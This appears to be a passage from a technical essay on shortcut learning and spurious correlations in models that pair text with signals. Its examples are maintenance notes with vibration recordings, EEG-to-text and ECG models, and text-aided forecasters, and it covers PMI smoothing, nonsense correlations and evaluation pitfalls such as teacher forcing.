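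Penalising large weights (weight decay) and adding random noise to the training images both lowered the spurious score with little loss of accuracy, though neither removed the effect completely. Limiting the size of each training step's gradient did not help. Two methods for making a trained network forget particular examples also left the score about the same. One continued training for 70 more passes without the altered images, and the other estimated their influence and subtracted it. An engineer who finds a misleading note after training may therefore have to retrain the model from scratch.

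The same sensitivity means that a small amount of deliberately planted data can harm a model.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that reducing a model's reliance on a spurious feature can raise its test loss on data like the training data. An engineer who chooses the weight decay by the loss on ordinary held-out pairs may therefore pick a value that leaves the shortcut in place.

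### From images to notes and recordings

Yang and colleagues tested only image classification, and they acknowledge that their results may not apply elsewhere. A classifier has a fixed set of classes, whereas a contrastive model can link a feature of the signal only to something in the text. A chance link in a log should also be harder to learn, because it is less uniform than an identical pattern added to several images. But a steady hum runs through a whole recording, much as the noise pattern covers a whole image, and a log with 319 notes has far fewer counterexamples than a collection of 50,000 images.

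The closest evidence comes from a contrastive model of images and captions. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly such a model memorises a pair. They trained one model with the pair and another without it, then compared how well each matched the image to its caption, relative to other images and captions. A large difference means the match depends on having seen that pair. In practice, they included or left out 5,000 pairs together, and shuffled the captions of 500 of them. The average memorisation score was 0.586 for the shuffled pairs and 0.440 for the correct ones.

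So a contrastive model can store pairs in which the text and image are unrelated. This is a weaker finding than Yang and colleagues', because a model that stores a false pair may not apply its words to new images. To test for this in a maintenance model, an engineer could adapt the spurious score by adding the supplier's name to held-out notes and counting how often this markedly raises their similarity to recordings from the suspect group.

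Wang and colleagues also found more memorisation in the text encoder than in the image encoder. Text-encoder memorisation may be less of a problem in the 2021 mill study, which kept its language model fixed and trained only a small network on top of it.

Varying the text reduced memorisation. When the model was trained on five captions per image instead of one, its average memorisation score fell from 0.438 to 0.423, and its accuracy on a separate image-recognition test rose from 63.1% to 64.9%. Captions written by a language model worked about as well as human ones. Adding a little random noise to the text vectors during training also reduced memorisation and raised accuracy. These methods could work for a maintenance log, but a language model that rewords notes might replace a rare technical term with a common, wrong one.

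### When the rare word names a real fault

Deleting rare words before training can discard valuable information from a log. Suppose that "fluting" also occurs twice in the invented log, with two recordings from the same group. The word names a real fault, a washboard pattern that stray electric current burns into a bearing, but its counts and PMI are identical to those of the supplier's name. No formula that uses only these counts can tell the two apart. A rare fault may also have a faint signal, which would make the link even harder to confirm.

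Wang and colleagues observed this trade-off when they removed the most memorised pairs and retrained the model. Removing up to about 100 of these pairs gave better accuracy than removing pairs at random. But somewhere between 400 and 800 removals, the model began to do worse than with random removals. In a second dataset, with 75,000 pairs, the turning point came between 1,600 and 3,200 removals. Their explanation is that the first pairs removed mostly have wrong captions, while later ones are unusual but correct and help the model learn about small groups. A log would have its own turning point, and an engineer would need a reliable test of the finished model to find it.

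A model can memorise a rare example without learning to generalise from it. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) examined training examples that go against a common spurious correlation. The networks got these examples right in training largely because a small number of neurons had memorised them, but did poorly on similar test examples. A model could likewise memorise both notes about fluting and still not recognise a third case.

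### Smoothing, minimum counts and false discoveries

An engineer who wants to list suspicious links, or to weight words before training, can correct PMI for small counts. Drug-safety researchers also have to deal with small counts when they search patient reports for side effects. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, the analysis plan for one such study, warns that a rare event can easily produce a false signal by chance. The plan uses a statistical model that initially assumes the drug and event are unrelated, which pulls estimates based on few reports towards zero.

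A simpler version adds a constant to both the observed count $O$ and the expected count $E$. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug, uses 0.5 and base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the corrected score is

$$\ln\frac{O+0.5}{E+0.5}$$

Another method, which *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020) attributes to Pantel and Lin, multiplies PMI by a discount:

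$$\frac{n_{wk}}{n_{wk}+1}\cdot\frac{\min(n_w,n_k)}{\min(n_w,n_k)+1}$$

The table applies these corrections to the invented log. The first column of scores covers both "fluting" and the supplier's name.

| Method | Word seen twice, both times in one group | Word seen twice, in two groups | BPFO and knocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PMI | 4.61 | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Add 0.01 to both counts | 4.20 | 3.52 | 2.30 |
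| Add 0.5 to both counts | 1.57 | 1.06 | 2.28 |
| Pantel and Lin's discount | 2.05 | 1.30 | 2.29 |
| Minimum count of 3 | removed | removed | 2.30 |

Adding 0.5 puts BPFO first and hardly changes its score, while adding 0.01 leaves the order unchanged. The order flips at about 0.2. *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, which used PMI to classify words as positive or negative, found that results from a small body of text depended strongly on this constant, and recommends choosing it by cross-validation. For a maintenance log, this could be done without fault labels by picking the constant whose scores best predict which words and signal groups occur together in held-out notes.

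The choice of correction also affects the results. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, another drug-safety study, classified 79 possible side effects by whether they were reported more or less often than expected. A simple correction for small counts left 76 classifications unchanged, but a shrinkage measure gave the same classification as the original for only 47. Part of this difference arose because the shrinkage measure also calculates the expected frequency differently.

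A minimum count is easier to apply but cruder. Qu and Xie kept only words that occurred more than 10,000 times, which still left 21,718 words because they had 400 million captions. In the invented log, a minimum of three occurrences would remove all 3,000 words that occur twice, including "fluting". It would also nearly eliminate words that fall entirely in one group by chance, since only about one in 10,000 words with three occurrences does so. But a word with ten or fewer occurrences would still score above BPFO if just one of them fell in a group by chance. The ibrutinib study requires an expected count above 3, which for a group of 100 recordings means more than 300 occurrences. That rule would keep BPFO but discard the name of every rare fault.

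Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of chance links among those that a test flags. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction used with the $z$-statistic, which limits the probability of even one false alarm and which no word seen twice could pass here. Suppose that 45 of the 3,000 words fall entirely in one group. Chance accounts for about 30 of them, so the false discovery rate is about two-thirds. For the rate to be 10%, about 300 words would have to fall entirely in one group. The 45 words would therefore fail any reasonable threshold, although about 15 of them probably have a link that isn't due to chance.

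Unlike smoothing or a minimum count, this estimate shows how many real links the engineer would lose by deleting the whole list. With only 45 words, it makes more sense to show them to a technician, who would probably recognise "fluting" at once. If nobody can judge a word, the engineer can keep it with a low weight and wait for it to occur again. Suppose a word with a real link falls in its group half the time, as BPFO does with knocks. At their next occurrence, an expected 7.5 of the 15 words with real links would fall in the same group again, compared with only 0.3 of the 30 coincidences. A word that passes this test has about a 96% chance of being more than a coincidence, provided the new note concerns a separate fault and is not a copy of an old one. The supplier's name could still pass if that supplier's parts are fitted on only one machine, because the link would then come from the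 machine's identity.

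## Rare events with a weak or misdated signal

A model may learn little about a rare fault even from a correct note, because most of the recordings paired with the note don't show the fault. For example, a note about outer-ring damage on roller R14 might be paired with 20 days of recordings, at four a day. If knocks from the damage appear on only two of those days, eight of the 80 pairs contain evidence of the fault, while all 80 contain R14's resonance.

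In the earlier plant with 32 rollers and four diagnoses, a batch has one pair from each roller. Recognising the diagnosis lowers the loss by 1.39 if every recording shows its fault, but by an average of only 0.14 if a tenth do. Recognising the roller lowers the loss by 3.47 in both cases, so it goes from being 2.5 times as useful as recognising the fault to 25 times. In the nine-tenths of pairs whose recordings don't show the fault, the model can lower its loss only by using an identity cue or by memorising.

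### Notes that cover too much or come too late

In 2021, Löwenmark and colleagues described such problems with three terms from research on imperfect labels. Supervision is inexact when one label covers a group of recordings and nobody has marked which ones show the fault. It is incomplete when most recordings have no label. A recording without a note may still come from a damaged machine, because analysts may not have found the damage yet. Supervision is inaccurate when a label is wrong, for instance because an analyst mistook minor damage for severe damage.

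Inexact supervision also distorts a model's score. In 2025, Löwenmark and colleagues gave the example of an asset with four signals, only one of which shows the fault. A perfect detector would agree with the note on one signal in four and score 25%. Signs of bearing damage can also rise enough to prompt a note and then nearly vanish.

A sensor on a roller made two recordings a day apart, just over two weeks after an analyst had written "BPFO clearly visible in env3, but low levels. Keep watch". The researchers searched the mill's database for the recording most similar to each. For the recording with the clearer peaks, the match came from a drying cylinder and was made eleven days before an analyst ordered a new bearing. For the other recording, the match was made eleven days before the note "Sensor shall be replaced next stop". That match showed no sign of a sensor fault, and the search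 probably returned it because the background noise was similar. A model that relied on the notes attached to the matches would diagnose a damaged bearing on one day and a bad sensor on the other.

Incomplete supervision may explain why, in the 2021 study, a spectrum with signs of outer-ring damage was highly similar to queries about cables and sensors as well as to queries about bearings. Löwenmark and colleagues suspected that some training recordings paired with cable and sensor notes contained bearing damage that the notes didn't mention.

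Late notes cause a different error. If a fitter replaces a bearing four days before the analyst writes the note, a window of ten days on either side of the note contains six days of the old bearing and 14 of the new one. Most of the pairs link the words for a damaged bearing to a healthy signal. Engineers can choose the window by the type of note, such as only earlier recordings for "sensor replaced" and recordings from both sides for "keep watch". They can also use a language model to choose the window for each note, but it can't recover an unrecorded repair date.

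Some notes don't correspond to a fault in the signal at any date. An analyst helped the researchers check ten predictions from the 2025 study. Two concerned regularly scheduled maintenance, and nothing in the earlier signals indicated a bearing fault.

### Many recordings, few observations

The mill data contain about 121 recordings for each note. This sounds like plenty of evidence, but a bearing changes little in the six hours between recordings. Suppose that some feature of the signal has variance $\sigma^2$, and that its values in recordings $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$. The variance of the average over $n$ recordings is then approximately

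$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1+2\rho+2\rho^2+\dots)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Independent recordings would give $\sigma^2/n$. The series is therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent recordings. With $n=121$ and an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.95, this is 121 × 0.05/1.95, or about three. An engineer who treats all 121 as independent will underestimate the standard error by a factor of about six. With a $\rho$ of 0.8, about 13 would remain.

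### Unrelated series that drift together

Slow change also makes unrelated series look correlated. For the correlation between two independent series with the same $\rho$, the formula for the effective number of observations uses $\rho^2$ in place of $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.95, 121 observations count as about six, so chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, compared with 0.09 for independent recordings.

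The statistician Udny Yule studied this problem in 1926. According to *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016), Yule found high correlations between time series that seemed unrelated by common sense. He called them nonsense correlations and linked them to the fact that such data are not random series. The usual model is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step. The correlation between two long, independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

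More sophisticated measures have the same problem. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, examined distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are independent and so also detects curved relationships. They simulated 2,000 pairs of independent random walks at each of seven lengths. The mean distance correlation stayed near 0.5 from 50 points to 5,000, and at 5,000 points 82% of the pairs exceeded 0.3. When they compared the random steps instead of the accumulated values, the mean at 5,000 points was 0.025.

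Using ranks helps only a little. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) calculated standard deviations of about 0.47 for Spearman's coefficient and 0.33 for Kendall's. With 2,000 points, the usual 5% significance thresholds are ±0.044 and ±0.029, so unrelated walks will nearly always appear significantly correlated.

Randomly shuffling one series and recalculating the correlation doesn't give a valid comparison either. Zhu and Xie proved that this test's chance of rejecting independence approaches certainty as the random walks get longer, because shuffling destroys the time order that produced the correlation. Their proof doesn't cover tests that preserve the order, such as shifting a whole series in time.

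In a mill, a roller's vibration may rise slowly over six months while the analyst gradually replaces one stock phrase with another. The two trends will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Correlating changes instead of levels reduces this risk, but it can hide slow wear, which is often what the engineer wants to detect.

The random walk is an extreme case. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2025) explains that the problem disappears in long series that are sufficiently stationary and have a short enough memory. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) describes a similar result for series in which each value retains a fixed fraction of the previous one. More data should help with a machine whose vibration keeps returning to its normal level. The random walk is a better model if the record covers only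 one slow rise before one repair.

### The paper-mill classifier

These problems affected the test of a classifier that Löwenmark and colleagues built in 2023. The classifier sorts sets of 50 recordings into the six groups of notes described earlier. They described each recording by simple statistics, such as its average, maximum and spread, and used these to train a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes.

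They drew each set of recordings at random from all those paired with notes in the same group. Single recordings had worked poorly because too many showed no fault. The test used 3,333 sets per group. The shares below come from the published counts, and the last column shows how often the classifier at least distinguished bearing notes from cable and sensor notes.

| Group of notes | Correct group | Correct kind of fault |
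|---|---|---|
| Cable replacement, ordered or done | 49% | 94% |
| Sensor to be replaced | 29% | 100% |
| Sensor replaced | 23% | 95% |
| Bearing replacement ordered | 70% | 76% |
| Bearing under observation | 59% | 99% |
| Bearing replaced | 66% | 90% |

The F1 score was only 50.7% for the six groups. It was 92.6% for the two merged groups, with cable and sensor faults as the class to detect. The classifier missed 385 of 9,999 sets with these faults and wrongly assigned 1,159 of 9,999 bearing sets to that class.

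The researchers suggest that some of these errors come from notes written days after a repair, when the recordings already look healthy. Late notes can't be the main cause, because 804 of the 1,159 misclassified bearing sets came from the group in which analysts had only ordered a new bearing.

The train-test split is a bigger problem than the errors. The researchers trained the classifier on days five to one before each note and tested it on the last day, so the same notes and assets appear in both the training and test data. They mention no held-out notes or machines. If successive recordings correlate at 0.95, recordings a day apart still correlate at 0.81, so the test partly repeats the training data. The researchers also report that this split gave better results than the alternatives they tried, which makes the score even more optimistic.

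Löwenmark and colleagues do not discuss what this means for identity cues, but if R14's notes are about cables, a classifier can get R14's test recordings right by recognising either a cable fault or R14's resonance. Drawing sets from many machines doesn't prevent this, because each group contains the same mixture of machines in training and in testing. The 92.6% could therefore come from recognising faults, machines or both. The laboratory tests that reused bearings have the same weakness.

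The confusion between groups doesn't show whether the classifier relies on machine identity or on signs of a fault. If each machine belonged to just one group, a classifier that relied only on identity should do well on all six. But an analyst may write "sensor shall be replaced" and then "replaced the sensor" about the same machine, so this classifier would confuse those two groups, as would one that relied on signs of a fault they share.

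A later experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations. In 2025, Löwenmark and colleagues took recordings around 120 notes from one paper machine and retrieved the ten most similar recordings for each. They then predicted one of five classes, such as bearing faults or replacements, by a vote over keywords in the retrieved notes. Accuracy was 82% when the search could return recordings from the same asset, but 36% when it could not. With same-asset recordings excluded, accuracy averaged across the five classes was 24%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

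The system retrieved a component's identity much more easily. When it had recordings from the same asset, it picked the right component out of 126 with an F1 score close to 80%. The researchers compare the problem to training a dog-breed classifier on photographs in which some backgrounds appear with only one breed. They conclude that a model trained on a component with a single fault might learn that component's noise, the fault or both.

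The drop from 82% to 36% overstates the role of the machine's background noise. Recordings from the same machine often have the same note, so the 82% partly reflects finding the answer itself. The keyword vote was also crude. A language model that used the same kind of search, excluding recordings from the same machine, but followed each machine over several weeks, was fully right in 72 of 130 cases and partly right in another 20. Another language model graded those answers, so the counts are uncertain, but they suggest that recordings from other machines contain some usable evidence of faults.

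### What pooling gains and what it hides

Combining recordings is a sensible response to faults that come and go. If a tenth of the recordings show the fault, a random set of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one that does, so the classifier rarely has to detect a fault from recordings that don't show it.

The result is hard to apply, however, because Löwenmark and colleagues drew each test set from a known group of notes. When a new alarm comes in, nobody knows its group, and all the available recordings come from one asset, so the 92.6% doesn't estimate accuracy on a single alarm. The number of test sets is also misleading. The data contain roughly 1,900 recordings per day, so if the last day is typical, each test recording appears in about 500 sets, and adding more sets can't make up for the small number of notes.

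Pooling recordings from a single asset avoids the need to know the group, but simple averaging can strengthen the identity cue. If a fault raises some feature by three standard deviations in a tenth of R14's 80 recordings, the average rises by only 0.3 standard deviations. With 80 independent recordings, that would be 2.7 standard errors and fairly easy to detect. With a correlation of 0.95, the 80 recordings carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the rise is only 0.4 standard errors. R14's resonance is in every recording, so averaging doesn't weaken it. Keeping the highest value instead of the average would better preserve the signal from a brief fault, but also the signal from a brief disturbance, such as someone knocking a cable.

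Another option is to require the evidence to persist. *Contrastive, Autoencoding, and Variational Representations for Telemetry-Driven RUL Prediction* (Rahat, 2026) used data from 117 water-treatment devices with no failure records. Company experts helped choose eleven warning signals and decided to treat a single active warning as noise and activity in three consecutive rows of data as a real decline. If false warnings were independent and occurred in 5% of rows, a run of three would start at about one row in 8,000. But false warnings from a loose cable also tend to persist. If each had an 80% chance of continuing into the next row, a run of three would start at about one row in 30. The rule would also miss any fault that shows in only two consecutive rows.

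### Missed faults and false alarms

The paper-mill test contained equal numbers of bearing sets and cable or sensor sets, but at most a fifth of the mills' alarms indicate faulty components. Löwenmark and colleagues attribute the rest to signal malfunctions. In the test, the classifier found 88.4% of the bearing sets and misclassified 3.9% of the others as bearing faults. The table applies these rates to 5,000 alarms, about a year's worth for one analyst. The last row uses the same rates for a rare fault, which is a generous assumption.

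| Share of alarms with the fault | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms | Chance that a reported fault is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 2,210 | 290 | 96 | 96% |
| 20%, the upper limit at the mills | 884 | 116 | 154 | 85% |
| 1%, a rare fault | 44 | 6 | 191 | 19% |

For the rare fault, about four out of five reports would be false, even though the classifier is no worse than in the first row. Raising the threshold would reduce the false reports but miss more of the 50 real cases. A model that never reported the fault would miss all 50 and still classify 99% of the alarms correctly.

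Small trials can't show how many false alarms a system will raise. In 2025, Löwenmark and colleagues ran their language-model system on 20 cases with recordings from after a replacement, and counted one false alarm and one redundant alarm. Each run covered less than three weeks, and they expect more false alarms over longer periods.

The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the machines, but an identity shortcut would concentrate them. If the only training example of a rare fault comes from R14, the model may keep reporting that fault on R14 after the repair and miss it when it first occurs on R9.

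## Models that ignore one of their two inputs

The shortcuts described so far link something in the text to something in the signal, such as an asset code to a roller's resonance. A model can also lower its training loss by using only one input. In signal neglect, the output depends on the text or on learned language patterns and hardly changes with the recording. In text collapse, the model's text branch gives nearly the same output for any text.

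Contrastive training largely prevents a model from ignoring either input. If an encoder gave every note the same vector, each recording would be equally similar to all $N$ notes in the batch, and the loss would stay at $\log N$, the same as guessing. Models that generate text, or that combine text and signal to predict something else, lack this protection because they can predict much of their output from common language patterns or past values.

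### Brain recordings and teacher forcing

The clearest evidence of signal neglect comes from attempts to turn brain activity into text. Researchers record electrical activity from a person's scalp (EEG) while the person reads a sentence, then train a model to generate the sentence from the recording. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested an influential model of this kind, which uses the pretrained language model BART, and two variants that use Pegasus and T5 instead. Their data, from the ZuCo collection, pair EEG with sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. No sentence occurs in both the training and the test set.

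Each model was trained once on EEG and once on random numbers, and both versions were then tested on both kinds of input. A model trained on random numbers can't have learned anything about brain activity, so its score shows how well a model can do using only patterns in text. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, which are roughly the percentage of generated words that also occur in the true sentence.

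| Language model | Trained and tested on EEG | Trained on EEG, tested on noise | Trained and tested on noise | EEG throughout, with teacher forcing | Noise throughout, with teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 13.7 | 13.9 | 14.2 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| Pegasus | 8.5 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| T5 | 16.6 | 15.4 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 43.6 |

BART and Pegasus scored slightly higher with noise than with EEG. T5 scored 1.2 points lower when noise replaced the EEG, and 1.1 points lower in a second experiment with a different mix of reading tasks, so it may have used the EEG a little. But in the second experiment, the version trained and tested only on noise scored 16.3, close to the 16.8 of the version trained and tested on EEG.

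The last two columns show how earlier studies could report much higher scores. In normal use, a text generator bases each new word on the words it has already written. With teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the true earlier words at every step. This is a standard training method, but in a test it reveals much of the answer.

Suppose a language model predicts the next word correctly 40% of the time when given the true preceding words. With teacher forcing, where the evaluator corrects each mistake before the next prediction, it will get about eight words right in a 20-word sentence. Without teacher forcing, its chance of getting the first five words all right is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. A score of about 40 can therefore look like partial success at decoding brain signals when the model has used only the preceding text.

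The outputs confirm this. For one lukewarm film review, the BART model with teacher forcing produced the same garbled sentence from EEG as from noise. Without teacher forcing, it produced sentences unrelated to the film, one from EEG about a man elected to the US House of Representatives and one from noise about a man educated at the University of Virginia.

### Better data or a better model

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ZuCo with eight models, including one pretrained on large amounts of EEG. Scores on EEG and noise were again statistically indistinguishable. The researchers attribute this to the data. The brain's response to a sentence varies from day to day, and ZuCo doesn't include recordings of the same person reading the same sentence on several occasions, so a model has little chance to learn which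 part of the signal is a response to the sentence.

They therefore recorded two people over eight days as they read short Chinese sentences and then silently repeated them. Some sentences appeared 16 times. Each model now predicted the vector that a fixed language model gives the sentence, instead of generating words, and its score was the correlation between the predicted and true vectors. The BART-based model scored 0.149 on EEG and 0.060 on noise, whereas on ZuCo it had scored 0.060 on both. The other seven models showed a similar gap on the new data.

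This is some evidence that EEG contains usable information about sentences, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The training and test recordings come from different sessions but share sentences, so a model only has to recognise which familiar sentence the person is thinking of. Adding sentences that were not in the test set didn't improve the results. For all eight models, the noise scores also match those on ZuCo to the last digit, although the sentences are different and in another language. This suggests that Zhang and colleagues reused the old figures instead of measuring new ones. If so, part of the gap could come from the change of dataset.

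Their own measurements show that little of the signal is specific to the sentence. They compared pairs of recordings using a measure of shared components, where a higher percentage means more similar signals.

| Pair of recordings | Same sentence | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, close in time | 21.7% | 21.5% |
| Same person, different days | 18.3% | 17.7% |
| Different people | 14.3% | 14.8% |

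The person and the time of recording affect the signal much more than the sentence does. Signals from different people were slightly less similar when the sentence was the same than when it differed. A model trained on such data has strong cues to identity but only a very faint real correspondence between text and signal. Recordings of a roller whose bearing has only just begun to wear pose a similar problem.

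Another approach is to change the model so that it can't easily work without the signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, built a system called SemKey that first predicts four properties of the sentence from the EEG: its topic, whether it is emotionally neutral, its length and how predictable its words are. SemKey puts these predictions into a prompt for a language model. It also changes the language model's attention, the mechanism by which a network looks up relevant information. The queries come from the text so far, but everything they can retrieve comes from the EEG.

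They then replaced the EEG with noise. "Content words" in the table is the percentage of the true sentence's meaningful words that the model recovered. The distance measures how much the generated sentences, as a group, differ from the real ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Content words, EEG | Content words, noise | Distance from real text, EEG | Distance from real text, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
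| Older BART-based model | 2.04% | 2.04% | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| GLIM | 1.24% | 0.56% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| SemKey | 2.71% | 0.04% | 0.26 | 1.27 |

The older model generated the same sentence for every input. GLIM, a 2025 model, still produced fluent sentences from noise, many of them beginning "He was". SemKey produced gibberish. Wang and colleagues consider this the right response to a meaningless input, and it shows that SemKey's output depends on its input. But random noise is unlike any EEG, so a network may produce gibberish simply because the input is unfamiliar. The result also doesn't show which features of the EEG the model uses.

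SemKey may also rely on identity cues. Its encoder receives the identity of the person and the dataset along with the EEG. SemKey predicts only two topics, film reviews and factual texts. These are the corpus's own categories, and people read them in separate tasks, so any trace of the reading task in the signal reveals the topic.

SemKey gets the topic right 83.5% of the time. If the two topics were equally common, a model using only that topic information would pick the right sentence out of two about 67% of the time, and out of 24 about 7% of the time. SemKey scored 72.3% and 16.2%. By this rough calculation, the topic alone could account for about three-quarters of SemKey's advantage over guessing in the two-sentence test, but much less in the 24-sentence test. A recording of the same person reading a different sentence in the same task would be a more informative control than noise.

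Word-overlap scores do not help detect this problem. Published BLEU scores for some of these systems count matches with several paraphrases of the true sentence, which rewards stock phrases. When Wang and colleagues compared the outputs with the original sentence alone, the older model, which generates the same sentence for everyone, had the highest BLEU-1 score at 11.9, ahead of SemKey at 9.0 and GLIM at 7.8.

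### Heart traces

An ECG is much more clearly linked to its report than an EEG is to a sentence, so a model has more to gain from using it, and the evidence that models ignore it is mixed. *Signal, Image, or Symbolic* (Han, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven ways of feeding ECGs into a language model that answers questions about them. To test the models' stability, the researchers added slight random noise to about half of the ECGs and a slow drift to some of those. No score changed by more than 0.13 percentage points, and they inferred that the language model makes limited use of the signal.

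The small effect of the added noise can't show whether the model ignores the signal or is just robust to small disturbances. The noise's standard deviation was 5% of the signal's, so the signal had 400 times the power of the noise. A cardiologist would give the same diagnosis with or without that noise, and so should a model that relies entirely on the signal. The researchers also mention earlier work in which the model's attention concentrated on the text, which better fits their explanation that the model neglects the signal.

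Removing the trace altogether reveals more about whether a model uses it. *ELF* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model that cuts the trace into 50 pieces and passes each one through a single layer to a language model. The model's answers matched the reference exactly in 58.6% of cases with the real trace, 39.9% with only the question, 39.8% with a trace of zeros and 37.8% with random noise.

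The model clearly uses the trace, which adds nearly 19 points to its score, but about two-thirds of the score remains without it. The same paper lists nine results for two earlier systems that received the trace, OpenTSLM and SLIP, and eight are below 39.9%. The earlier systems' scores on this test are therefore no evidence that they used the trace. The scores don't prove that the systems ignored it either, partly because the systems used other language models.

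The 19 points may overstate how much the heart trace contributes. ELF was trained on questions paired with traces, so questions alone were unlike its training data. A model trained only on questions might score higher than 39.9%, which would shrink the gap. The researchers caution that these results don't establish that the model understands heart traces.

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's initial answer separately from the evidence it gives. The benchmark contains more than 6,400 cases covering 17 diagnoses, with about equal numbers of patients with and without the diagnosis. A model first answers yes or no to the diagnosis. Then, for each finding the diagnosis requires, it follows four steps: choose the criterion, decide whether the finding is present, locate or measure it on the trace, and decide whether the diagnosis is now certain. The "depth"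 is the average number of steps completed before the first error.

They repeated the test on three models twice, once without the ECG trace and once with the trace of a patient who had a different diagnosis. The table shows the results for cases from PTB-XL, one of their two data sources.

| Model | Yes-or-no accuracy: own trace | No trace | Another patient's trace | Depth: own trace | No trace | Another patient's trace |
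|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 84.4% | 55.4% | 54.9% | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| ECG-R1 | 85.9% | 50.1% | 54.2% | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 55.1% | 55.5% | 2.08 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

GEM and ECG-R1, which specialise in heart traces, depend heavily on the trace for the first answer. Their accuracy falls to near 50% when the trace is replaced with another patient's, as it would for a model that read every trace perfectly. Such a model would answer "no" for nearly every substitute trace, which counts as wrong for patients who have the diagnosis and right for the others. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, was much less accurate with the original traces, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

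By contrast, the models kept 72–91% of their depth scores across both sources when given no trace or the wrong one. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models use the trace for an overall impression but not for the detailed evidence. They are probably right, but the percentages exaggerate the point. The first step needs only textbook knowledge, and the second is often a yes-or-no question. A model that knew every criterion and guessed at every finding would therefore reach a depth of about 1.5 without any trace, which is most of the depth in the table.

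The rates for completing a whole chain of steps are better evidence. Two physicians completed 56% and 71% of the PTB-XL cases they tried. ECG-R1 completed 6.4% with the right trace, 3.4% with another patient's and 0.4% with none. Gemini 3 Flash completed 6.8% with the right trace and 5.4% with another patient's. Some of the completions with the wrong trace may be legitimate, because the substitute can lack the same finding as the original. Even so, a model can give the right diagnosis from the signal and then justify it with details that didn't come from the signal, and an analyst who checks the generated report for plausible reasoning would not notice.

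*ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that responds with a request for the missing trace when given only a question, and whose answers lose clinical coherence when the signal is noise. It gives examples but no rates. Stronger evidence that the model uses the signal comes from another part of the paper, which was not designed to test whether the model ignores an input.

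The researchers gave the model 5,442 heart traces and asked set questions about conditions that normally require an ultrasound scan. The questions did not describe the patients, and the model had no other information about them, so a model that ignored the traces could not have told one patient from another. The patients it picked out would have had each condition at about the average rate. Overall, 19.5% of patients had a thickened heart wall, compared with 78.7% of those the model picked out. For moderate or severe narrowing of the aortic valve, the figures were 5.3% and 55.2%.

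Because the text is held constant, the answers must depend on the trace. However, a trace may also reveal a patient's age or sex, and the model could rely on these instead of signs of a heart wall or valve condition, because these conditions are more common in some groups than in others.

### A forecasting gain that came from a column of numbers

When a forecasting model ignores one of its two inputs, it is usually the text. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues audited three systems, Aurora, MM-TSFlib and TATS, in *Semantics or Structure?* (2026). Each system predicts a time series from its past values and accompanying text. All three had shown gains from text on Time-MMD, a benchmark with data and reports from nine fields, including health, energy and traffic.

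The audit kept all the numbers fixed and replaced the text with an empty string, a meaningless fixed phrase, the text of another row in the same field, text from a different field, or a sentence that listed the true future values. The table shows how much each replacement changed the mean squared error. A plus sign means a larger error.

| Text given to the model | Aurora | MM-TSFlib | TATS |
|---|---|---|---|
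| Empty string | +0.02% | +0.05% | 0.00% |
| Fixed phrase | +0.03% | +0.16% | 0.00% |
| Another row, same field | 0.00% | −0.01% | 0.00% |
| Different field | −0.01% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| True future values | +0.02% | −0.14% | 0.00% |
| Text branch switched off | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.54% |

Replacing the text changed the average error by less than 0.5% in every case. A forecaster for energy data did as well with text from an unrelated field as with the right report. The result for text containing the future values is weaker evidence than it seems that the models ignore text, because their language models split numbers into fragments that don't preserve their size. The audit didn't include a sentence such as "a sharp rise is expected", which would have been a fairer test.

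The last row presents a puzzle. In MM-TSFlib and TATS, switching off the text branch does increase the error, although changing the text does not. Sridhar and colleagues found the reason in the code. The benchmark comes with an extra column of numbers, a simple forecast computed from the past values of each series. TATS mixes this column, $p$, directly into its prediction:

$$\hat y=(1-w)\,f(x,t)+w\,p,\qquad w=0.5$$

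Here $x$ is the past values, $t$ the text and $f$ the forecasting network. Half of the output is therefore the ready-made forecast. MM-TSFlib adds the column to the output of its text branch, $g(t)$, and gives the sum a smaller weight:

$$\hat y=(1-w)\,f(x)+w\,\big(g(t)+p\big),\qquad w=0.1$$

In both systems, a single switch turns off the text and the column together, so the "with text" and "without text" conditions differed in both.

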